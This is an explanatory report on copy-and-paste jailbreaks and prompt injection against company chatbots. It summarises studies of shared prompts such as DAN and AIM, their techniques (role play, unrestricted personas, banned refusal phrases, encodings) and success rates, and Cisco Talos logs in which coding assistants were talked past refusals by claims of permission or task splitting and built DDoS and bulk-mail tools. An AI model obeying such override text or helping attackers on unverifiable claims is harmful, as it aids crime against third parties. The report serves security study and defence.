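# Copy-and-paste jailbreaks and the ease of attacking customer-facing chatbots

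## What a jailbreak is and which skills it takes

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one small piece (a token) at a time. *Model providers* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. A *company chatbot* is a model that a business or public body rents and offers to customers or visitors through a chat window.

Such chatbots are also common outside large firms. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched snapshots of the public web for 17 chatbot plugins, add-ons that let the owner of a small website install a chatbot without programming one. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025, including sites of universities, local governments and airports. When they checked 200 of the sites by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. But the count leaves out the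 more expensive products that larger companies tend to buy.

Model providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. To *jailbreak* a model is to get it to produce the forbidden output anyway. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the word to software security, where it means getting around restrictions that a manufacturer builds into its product. They define a *jailbreak prompt* as a set of instructions that a user places before a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. The user can reuse the same instructions with different requests. The best-known example, "Do Anything Now", circulates in many versions.

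### The parts of a company chatbot

Suppose a visitor to an online kitchenware shop asks its chatbot about a late parcel. The model receives the question as the last item in a much longer text.

The text opens with the *system prompt*, the shop's standing instructions to be polite, answer questions about products, deliveries and returns, and decline everything else. Visitors normally do not see it. After the system prompt, software adds the passages from the shop's returns policy and product pages that best match the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The earlier messages of the conversation follow. The shop may also have connected *tools*. To look up an order, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text for the model to use in its reply.

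Shops write little of their chatbots' system prompts themselves. Kaya and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 219 live chatbots and found that 76% were small variations on templates from the plugin's maker or from elsewhere. Some instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's purpose appeared in 97% of the prompts, but these instructions varied widely in strictness. About a third set explicit limits on unrelated tasks, while another third were mostly directions to act as a cheerful sales agent. Two months after the most popular plugin began to support tools, the researchers counted 144 chatbots with tools switched on, including 43 with web search, 40 with appointment booking and 42 with tools the site's own developers had defined, for jobs such as order tracking.

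### Whose rules an attack breaks

The kitchenware chatbot is subject to both the provider's safety rules, which apply wherever the model runs, and the shop's instructions, which apply only on the shop's site. The shop's instructions forbid many things that the provider allows.

A jailbreak gets a chatbot to break the provider's rules. Kaya and colleagues describe it as involving two parties, the provider and a user the provider cannot trust. Prompt injection involves a third, the company that built the application. In *direct prompt injection*, a visitor types something that makes the chatbot disregard the company's instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, the injected instructions are in material the chatbot reads, such as a customer review on a product page, and they can affect a visitor who has done nothing unusual. The injected instruction need not be harmful in itself. For example,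 asking a shop's chatbot to write a short program breaks none of the provider's rules, but the shop pays for every answer and never meant to offer free programming.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a widely used list of security risks, divides the subject differently. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. According to SC Media, a trade publication, OWASP's definition stayed close to jailbreaks in 2023 but had widened by 2025, with clearer distinctions between direct and indirect injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 practitioners put prompt injection at the top of the list for the third year running. The number of recorded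 incidents was fairly low, so the ranking reflects concern more than counted damage. For a company, dividing attacks by the number of parties involved is probably more useful, since it shows whose rules failed and who can repair them.

The difference shows in what can go wrong at the kitchenware shop.

| What the chatbot does | Whose rules it breaks |
|---|---|
| Gives a rude answer: it insults a customer, or mocks the shop's own pans | The shop's; also the provider's if the abuse is bad enough |
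| Does off-task work: it writes a visitor's programming homework | The shop's only |
| Makes a false promise: it "confirms" a refund that the shop does not offer | The shop's only, in most cases |
| Leaks a record: it gives one customer's address to another | The shop's, and usually the provider's |
| Gives dangerous instructions: it explains how to make a poison | The provider's, and the shop's too, since poisons are not kitchenware |

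A single pasted text may get the chatbot to break either set of rules or both. If the text tells the model to forget its instructions and play a character without limits, the chatbot may well do the homework but still refuse to discuss poison, because the provider never trained the model to refuse homework.

Unlike the other entries in the table, the leaked record depends on what the shop lets the chatbot reach, because no wording can extract an address the chatbot can't access. The shop sets that access when it connects the order-lookup tool and chooses what checks the tool makes before returning a record. The knowledge behind dangerous instructions is in the provider's model, and the visitor could make the same request to that model somewhere else. The false promise may not need an attacker, since models also make mistakes when customers ask honest questions.

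### Why ordinary language works as an attack

Older attacks on websites required some knowledge of code. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form field, such as a box for a surname, and a badly built site runs the fragment as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

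A language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, an applicant hides a line in a CV that orders a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may follow that line just as it follows the recruiter's instructions. Providers do label the parts of the text by origin and train their models to give the system prompt more weight than a visitor's message. David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They lower the risk but do not remove it. He is also wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can endlessly rephrase them.

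In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare a language model to a drive-through worker. The worker would not hand over the money in the till if a customer slipped that demand into a burger order, because the worker knows who is asking and what the job involves. A model receives the order and the demand through the same channel, and its training inclines it to satisfy the user. Schneier and Raghavan add that nobody yet knows how much of this weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way providers train them.

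This explains why the company's rules can fail, since they are sentences in the prompt. The provider's safety rules are trained into the model, so their failure needs a further explanation. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard one, proposing two ways safety training fails.

They named one of them *competing objectives*. Providers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that safety conflicts with the other two. The researchers tested this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 32 requests drawn from the providers' own safety tests. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them. It answered 22% when the prompt also told it to begin its reply with an eager opening, but only 6% when the prescribed opening was a neutral greeting. When the prompt banned the usual phrases of a refusal, GPT-4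 answered 25%, and when those rules were reversed, it answered none. Since 22% of 32 requests is only seven answers, the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is that small changes to the wording around a request strongly affected whether GPT-4 answered it.

The other failure is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns language from a much larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some inputs that it has not learned to refuse. Text in an unusual encoding was the clearest case. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34% of the forbidden requests in that form, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded requests and answered 3%. GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, and that safety mechanisms need to be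 as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

That conclusion applies to all *safeguards*, meaning everything intended to stop forbidden output: the model's training, input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. Narrow fixes did not stop jailbreaks in 2023. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every request framed as role play, even a harmless one, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But for each of the 32 forbidden requests, at least one other attack in the collection worked on it.

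Providers have since replaced all three models, so these percentages are evidence about a mechanism but only weak evidence about current products. The mechanism is also still a hypothesis, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the providers' training data and could confirm their account only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on that hypothesis, testing mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model can withstand one at a time.

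### Four parts of the skill barrier

If attacks consist of ordinary sentences, the remaining obstacle is knowing which sentences to use. The *skill barrier* is the knowledge and effort a person needs to make an attack work. It can be divided into four parts: inventing an attack, finding one that somebody else invented, using it, and making use of the answer.

When people call jailbreaking difficult, they usually mean inventing the prompt. Yu and colleagues write that designing a jailbreak prompt often takes considerable creativity and manual work, but in their study of 92 participants, people often succeeded regardless of their expertise in language models. Someone who copies a prompt does not have to design one.

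Finding a jailbreak prompt takes a search engine and some judgement. Prompts have circulated on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites where visitors voted on them. The votes give newcomers a rough guide to which prompts worked at the time.

Using the prompt can be as simple as pasting it and adding a request. But a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 75% of the forbidden requests when given a popular prompt from a sharing site, while Claude v1.3 answered none. A visitor to the kitchenware shop usually can't tell which model the chatbot uses. Kaya and colleagues tried to identify the models on live sites by asking chatbots for their knowledge cutoff dates, but gave up because many answers reflected dates in the company's own documents. A person who copies prompts doesn't need to understand any of this and can try one prompt after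 another. That takes patience, and each failed attempt is another chance for the company or the provider to notice.

Copying a jailbreak doesn't help with the last part, which is using the answer. How much this matters depends on what the person wants. For a rude answer, a screenshot is enough. Free code is useful to someone who can run it and check whether it works. To use dangerous instructions, a person has to recognise errors in the text, obtain materials and carry out physical steps, and a jailbreak prompt doesn't provide any of those skills. The answer may also be worse than what the same model would write without the jailbreak, a loss known as the *jailbreak tax*.

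### Terms for measuring an attack

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which an attack gets the output it seeks. Each study sets its own definition, which greatly affects the result. For GPT-4, Wei and colleagues recorded 94% with their best single attack and 100% when they counted a request as a success if any of 28 attacks worked on it. Repeated attempts also raise the rate. If an attempt works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time then has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, so this is a rough guide, but an attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be a serious risk when attackers can easily try again.

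Studies also define success differently. Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the topic as a success without scoring its quality or accuracy, though they noted that the answers often looked informative. Yu and colleagues also had people rate how detailed the answers were. Neither measure establishes whether anyone could have acted on the answers.

*Capability uplift* is how much more able a person is to cause serious harm with the model than with the best alternative open to them, such as a textbook, a search engine or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. A jailbreak can have a success rate of 100% and an uplift of zero if the model repeats what the first page of search results already contains. Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that attackers still had good reason to jailbreak commercial models, because small open models performed worse and large ones needed expensive hardware.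 As open models improve or become cheaper to run, that argument weakens and jailbreaking a commercial model provides less uplift.

A *threat model* is a description of what is to be protected, from whom, and what those people can do. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only type into a chat window, cannot change the system prompt or earlier messages, and may adjust the wording after each reply. Someone with a copied prompt is in a similar position. Kaya and colleagues assumed a website visitor who can also post reviews and alter the messages that the browser sends to the chatbot. Altering those messages takes some technical knowledge, so a success rate obtained that way does not show how often a visitor with only a copied prompt would succeed.

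## Jailbreak prompts shared online and found in attackers' logs

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the largest measurement of jailbreak prompts shared online. The final version of the paper, from 2024, covers posts from December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2023. They collected 15,140 prompts of every kind from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat rooms that people join by invitation), three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

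The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels to sort the prompts. They took every prompt tagged "jailbreak" from FlowGPT, a website where people publish and tag prompts, and every prompt from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that people can recognise a jailbreak prompt but doesn't measure how many of the users' labels were right. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of how to detect jailbreaks. They judged its labels inaccurate and redid them by hand. The count of 1,405 jailbreak prompts is therefore approximate, and it covers only the places where the original researchers looked.

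Most of the people who posted jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that did so, 632 posted just one prompt. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each. The busiest account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, adapting them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared. In the comments, users mostly discussed whether a prompt worked, which a newcomer could not assume.

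### Families of copied text

Many jailbreak prompts are edited copies of other jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and converted the result into a similarity score. They linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5, which produced about 4,500 links among nearly a million possible pairs. They then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard clustering method, to divide the prompts into 131 groups, with most links falling within a group.

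Shen and colleagues call these groups "communities", although their members are texts, not people. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140 groups, so the total doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. The method detects copied wording, so two prompts that use the same trick in different words end up in different groups.

About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in such a group across two sources over 42 days. For the 11 larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that people kept copying these prompts because they worked. That can be only part of the explanation, because in tests on GPT-3.5, prompts from the large groups succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a random sample from the small groups.

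The oldest and most widespread large group of prompts consists of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, and its close variants. The prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN and repeatedly says that DAN need not follow the rules. The earliest copy Shen and colleagues found was posted on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Within about a month, variants had appeared on other forums and on Discord, including some with a game in which the character lost points for refusing. A second large group dates from February 2023. Its prompts were on average more than twice as long as those in the DAN group and combined the invented character with other tricks, such as a pretend developer mode. The researchers found no copies from the original group posted after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had changed its models so that DAN no longer worked.

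Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites about 23 days later. One group of prompts stayed on Discord for more than three months before appearing anywhere else. Users there asked each other in the comments not to post the prompts publicly, to keep outsiders from detecting them. From September 2023, the websites supplied at least three quarters of the jailbreak prompts each month. Some users had begun to publish a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service, so visitors would not have to paste the prompt themselves.

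### The devices that shared prompts use

Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts, partly from the same forums, servers and websites, so the two collections probably overlap a good deal. They focused more on how the prompts work and sorted them by the technique each one uses.

| Category | What the prompt does | Prompts | Average length in words | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI | Asks the model to imitate another AI system, or a version of itself with fewer limits | 218 | 359 | 27% |
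| Role play | Gives the model a character or an imaginary situation | 141 | 253 | 24% |
| Structured response | Prescribes the form of the answer | 42 | 117 | 20% |
| Hybrid | Combines several devices | 37 | 318 | 29% |
| Disguised intent | Presents the request as research, testing or a joke | 10 | 40 | 21% |

The success rates come from tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, using requests from a list of 161 that OpenAI's policies forbade. The rates are generous because the researchers counted any reply short of a refusal as a success, even if it contained no information, and left out prompts that forum users had voted down. Even so, a randomly chosen prompt from the collection would have failed about three times in four.

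Four of the 448 prompts worked across all three models. A prompt counted as working if it avoided a refusal more than half the time and if the best of its five replies to each request scored above 1 on average, on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer). The second threshold is low, since a reply with no useful information already scores 1.

Yu and colleagues took the strongest of the four, a role-play prompt called AIM, and altered it piece by piece. Renaming the character the model plays made little difference, but removing the passages about the character's lack of scruples, or the order never to refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. So many versions of the same prompt may circulate because people can rename and decorate it without stopping it from working, even if they don't know why it works.

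### What the prompts achieved in 2023

Shen and colleagues used a stricter test than Yu and colleagues, counting a success only if the reply answered the question. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including fraud, malware, legal opinions and political lobbying. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and asked each of the 390 questions five times with each of the 55 prompts. This makes 107,250 test runs, which the paper calls test questions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM-2 and three smaller open models.

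On GPT-3.5 the prompts raised the average success rate from 41% to 69%. The starting figure is high because the model rarely refused questions on some subjects. It answered 97% of questions about political lobbying when asked directly, but only 90% with a jailbreak prompt, because some prompts led it to refuse. The effect of a jailbreak is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52% on average and to 100% with the best prompt.

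Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The researchers tested the March 2023 versions of both models, and later versions might have resisted the oldest prompt while it was still online.

For GPT-3.5 the researchers checked this directly, by repeating the test on two later versions.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
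|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most had stopped working by November. The model still answered plain questions as readily as before, so OpenAI had apparently not made it stricter in general. When the researchers combined the failed prompts with a simple sum, the November version refused to do the sum. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves.

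Such a safeguard worked well against old prompts pasted unchanged, but less well against prompts with small changes. Automatic rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original. Three prompts from the small groups, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

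A company that puts a chatbot on its website can add its own filter. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on the March version of GPT-3.5, and these lowered the average success rate of jailbreak prompts by 9, 3 and 2 percentage points. OpenAI's filter, the best of the three, lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 points.

All these results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and providers have since replaced the commercial ones several times. The results also cover only the supply of jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues know how many people posted prompts, but not how many copied them, what those people asked, or whether anyone acted on an answer. A forum member who wants ChatGPT to swear may well paste the same text as one who wants help with fraud.

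### Whether old prompts still circulate and still work

People still find and reuse the DAN prompt. *From Show Programmes to Data* (2025), a paper about using language models to extract information from theatre programmes, took a version from a public web page and placed it before an ordinary request to Anthropic's Claude. The prompt was nearly three years old by then, and the copy, reprinted in the paper's appendix, names Claude and Anthropic where the original named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The purpose was harmless, and the example is no evidence that the prompt has any effect on a current model.

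The audience for such prompts has also grown. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues described it, and about 141,000 by May 2025, according to *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025). Reddit banned the forum in December 2025, when it had over 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site. Many of them moved to Discord. The ban removed a large public archive and probably made prompts harder for newcomers to find. It may also have made prompts harder for providers to monitor, since some Discord users in 2023 kept theirs to themselves.

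It is less clear whether the old prompts still work. Fire and colleagues tested a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many leading models, including commercial ones, were still vulnerable to it. They then developed a more general version that worked on nearly all the models they tried. When they reported it, several providers did not reply, and others said their bug bounty programmes did not cover jailbreaks. The article does not name the models tested or give success rates, so readers can't tell how many were vulnerable or how often the method failed.

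More recently, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested 70 published jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AIM, the 2023 prompt that Yu and colleagues had analyzed, was among the three most successful on average. Another of the three succeeded 73% of the time across the models but only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. So a provider can train a model to withstand a well-known prompt, and several evidently haven't. Open-weight models are also easier to attack because no provider filters the messages between the user and the model. Apart from a small test on xAI's Grok, Shukla and colleagues did not test commercial services, where the results could be quite different.

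Providers can block jailbreak prompts by retraining the model or by adding a separate filter that reads each message before the model does. Retraining a large model is expensive and slow, and Piet and colleagues write that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A filter is cheaper and much faster to update. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of jailbreak prompts from 2023. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% within nine months, as new prompts replaced the ones it had learned. When they retrained it every week on its own past judgements, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period and wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand.

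This suggests that shared prompts change slowly enough that a provider could keep up with them. The figures are probably somewhat too optimistic. Piet and colleagues had no access to providers' traffic, so they simulated it, partly by drawing prompts in proportion to their votes on a sharing website. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the filter and do not write prompts to get past it, which is reasonable for people who copy prompts but not for those who write them.

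### Jailbreaks for sale

Attackers can also buy access to a model that does not refuse, so they don't have to find a jailbreak prompt or replace one that stops working. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research, describes underground sellers who offer "jailbroken" models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT for writing phishing messages and malicious software.

These sellers compete with free uncensored models, which are open-weight models that somebody has altered, or trained from the start, to rarely refuse requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched for the names of these models on three underground forums and found 16,106 listings. In some of them, skilled users explained how to set up an uncensored model on one's own computer as an alternative to the paid services. One user published the code for a complete private chatbot. Following such instructions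 takes more technical ability than pasting a prompt into a website, so the paid services may mostly be selling convenience.

The number of listings does not show how many people buy the product or how well it works. For a company with a chatbot, it matters more that determined criminals have alternatives to that chatbot. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that several attackers, instead of paying for their own access, seemed to be using AI accounts belonging to companies they had breached.

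### What attackers typed into coding assistants

The prompts attackers type are harder to find than the ones people publish on forums, but in August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of criminals' prompt logs. The logs came from coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which write and run programs for a user and save a record of the conversation on the user's machine. Talos found the logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios.

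This evidence is unusually direct, but it comes only from attackers who left their files unprotected. Those who protect their files may differ in skill and in the care they take with prompts. Talos gives no total for the logs or the attackers, so its statement that "most" of them got past the safeguards can't be converted into a rate. Cisco also sells security products, which gives it an interest in showing that AI companies' safeguards are not enough. Finally, a coding assistant differs from a company chatbot because its provider intends it for technical work, often including security work, while a shop's chatbot has no reason to discuss an attack on a server.

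Talos found that attackers mostly got the model to go ahead by stating that the work was allowed. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some attackers claimed to own the machines they wanted to attack. Others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. A few wrote the claim into a file that the assistant reads at the start of each session, so they did not have to repeat it. Attackers also commonly split a job across several sessions, none of which looked harmful by itself.

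Little of this resembles the prompts on the forums. In Yu and colleagues' collection, disguised intent was the smallest category, with 10 of 448 prompts. Most of the rest used invented characters or imaginary AI systems. Perhaps people don't share sentences that anyone could think of. If so, collections of shared prompts leave out attacks that are even easier than copying, at least where the provider allows similar work for legitimate users.

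Whether a claim of permission counts as a jailbreak is debatable. Helping would often be proper if the claim were true, and a model has no good way to check it. Biasini made much the same point to Axios, saying that he had hoped for more protection but that the models also have to be useful to people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A provider that refused all such requests would lose those customers, and one that asked for proof would need a way to verify it.

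Some of Talos's own cases support a milder verdict than its general one, that the safeguards "did not provide much protection". One assistant refused to run an attack program against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also declined to build a fake staff form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, however, it helped the same user test passwords against a site when the user said they owned it. Assistants often asked beginners hunting for bug bounties to prove they had permission. The safeguards seem inconsistent rather than ineffective, though the difference may not matter to an attacker who can open a new session.

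### A botnet operator with little programming skill

One set of logs belonged to someone who wanted tools for a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. This person seemed to know little about programming but had a clear idea of what the tools should do. They told the model they were testing protection they had developed for their home networks. The model asked some questions about the targets and then wrote the tools.

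The operator then complained that bots, the hijacked machines that send the traffic, were not connecting properly and that a file was too big for the server. They also mentioned Android TVs, which are hard to explain as part of a home test. The model's objections grew stronger as the number of connected devices rose, although the operator kept insisting that the devices were their own virtual machines and that the traffic was simulated. The model had delivered the basic tools before these refusals, but the operator could not repair or extend them alone and had to persuade the model again after each fault.

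According to Talos, the operator already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs and could perhaps start earning money from attacks if they could get the model to comply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the operator as "eventually" controlling them, which makes it sound as if the botnet came from using the model. Talos's wording doesn't make clear how much of the network the operator gained by using the model.

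In a similar case, an experienced sender of bulk email with limited programming ability had an assistant build a system that tested millions of old addresses by sending real messages to them. The assistant at first described the plan as close to phishing, but it dropped the objection when the user claimed that the recipients were former members of the user's website. Talos found that the user's own data contradicted this claim. The system sent mail, but the digital signature that lets a mail service verify the sender failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to restrict the messages. In much of the log, the assistant was repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

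Attackers with more expertise accomplished more with AI models. A French-speaking operator, whom Talos rates as a modest programmer but fairly competent at running intrusions, used an assistant to turn published research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. The target list held 9,180 hosts, and the files Talos recovered contained data from 54 of them. The makers of Hephaestus, a set of tools that divides an attack among more than a dozen AI agents, ran whole campaigns without human supervision and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused any of their requests.

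Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. This is consistent with the cases and with the distinction between getting an answer and being able to use it. However, Talos judged skill largely from the same logs that recorded the results, so some attackers may look less skilled because their projects went badly. The logs also don't measure how much AI added to attackers' capabilities, which would take a controlled experiment.

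## Experiments on how much skill an attack takes

Forum posts and attackers' logs come from people who had already decided to attack a model, so they give little idea of how well an ordinary person would do. To test this, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked each to jailbreak ChatGPT.

All 92 participants had used ChatGPT before, and 59 of them were between 18 and 25 years old. They rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the 46 who chose 5 or below as novices and the other 46 as experts. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other 23 had to work without AI help.

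Every participant had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. They had to start a new conversation for each attempt, so nobody could spread an attack over several messages. Human raters scored the replies for detail on the same 0-to-3 scale used for the forum prompts. For each participant, the researchers recorded the best score and the sum of all scores.

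### How novices and experts went about it

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake news story, as did 11 of the experts. All of these requests failed. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again.

Many novices later succeeded with strategies of their own. Some claimed that the story would keep somebody safe, and everyone who did so got at least one detailed answer. Yu and colleagues had not seen this approach in their collection of shared prompts. It resembles the claims of permission in the criminals' logs that Cisco Talos analysed. In both cases the user gives a respectable reason that the model can't check, which takes no technical knowledge.

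The experts relied more on what they had already seen. Forty-one of them imitated known jailbreak prompts, often reusing the names of characters such as DAN. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because they had no examples in mind. But the experts scored higher, getting detailed answers more often. They were also more likely to succeed several times in different ways, while some novices got only refusals.

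The best scores of people who had help from ChatGPT did not differ significantly from those of people who did not (p = 0.1159, above the researchers' threshold of 0.1). Nine people asked ChatGPT to write a jailbreak prompt, and it refused. Others had more success when they asked for help with only part of the task, such as rephrasing a draft. Yu and colleagues suggest that people didn't need the help, since those who worked alone also did well.

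This result is only weak evidence that AI help was useless, because a test with 46 people in each group can easily miss a moderate benefit. The reported p-value also doesn't quite match the test statistic of −1.4373, which would normally give a two-sided p-value of about 0.15 for groups of this size. Neither p-value is significant, so the conclusion stays the same.

### Whether expertise matters

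Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise". Their results support the claim that novices often succeeded, but expertise helped. The researchers conclude from the scores that prior knowledge had an effect. The significance test in their quantitative results compares people with and without ChatGPT's help, not novices with experts, so it doesn't show that expertise made no difference.

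The task was also fairly easy. When Yu and colleagues tested the prompts from forums, misinformation was the easiest of six subjects to elicit. Success rates ranged from 31% to 40% depending on the technique, compared with 17% to 27% for harmful instructions and 4% to 16% for sexually explicit content. GPT-3.5 was also easier to jailbreak than GPT-4. Someone who can get GPT-3.5 to write fake news may well fail to get poison instructions from it, and is more likely to fail with a better-guarded model.

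The study classed participants as novices or experts by how they rated their own knowledge. Few rated themselves 8 or higher, so real specialists might do much better than the study's experts. The sample was also young, and the researchers had trouble finding older people with enough experience of chatbots.

Participants needed some persistence to succeed, producing at least 766 failed prompts, or more than eight each on average. The researchers gave them no prompts to paste, so the study mainly measured how well people can invent an attack, a skill that copying makes unnecessary. A novice with access to a prompt-sharing website in 2023 would probably have had an easier time than the novices in the study.

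### Fifteen proprietary models in May 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated this study with current models, so evidence about them comes from professional testers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) describes Cisco's test of 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Customers can use these models over the internet but cannot download them.

Cisco's team sent each model 2,006 prompts as single messages with no follow-up. In a separate test of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The strategies included role play, rewording a refused request, splitting a request into parts and escalating gradually, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026).

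The success rate ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with one message and from 7.9% to 88.3% over a conversation. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
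| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nearly all single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 failed, but about a quarter of the attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded. Rewording a request after a refusal takes more patience than expertise, so a low success rate for single messages probably understates what a persistent visitor could achieve. The test doesn't show how well a novice would do, though, because security researchers chose the prompts and strategies.

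Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded much less often in conversations than with a single message. This is odd, because someone who can hold a conversation can do everything that someone with a single message can, so extra messages should never lower the success rate. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of messages, most likely in the requests and techniques they used. As a result, the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of conversation alone for any of the models.

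The conversation figures are shares of attacks, not of conversations. Conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher.

When the team turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning setting, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, the attack success rate over a conversation fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A company that rents the model chooses this setting, but its visitors usually can't see it. Conley and Chang want providers to publish how such settings affect safety.

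Cisco tested the models without a company's system prompt or added filters, so a chatbot on a real website may be easier or harder to attack. The team also chose many of its prompts because they were hard for models to resist, so the rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in daily use. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. According to SiliconANGLE, it plans to use them to inform its own AI security product.

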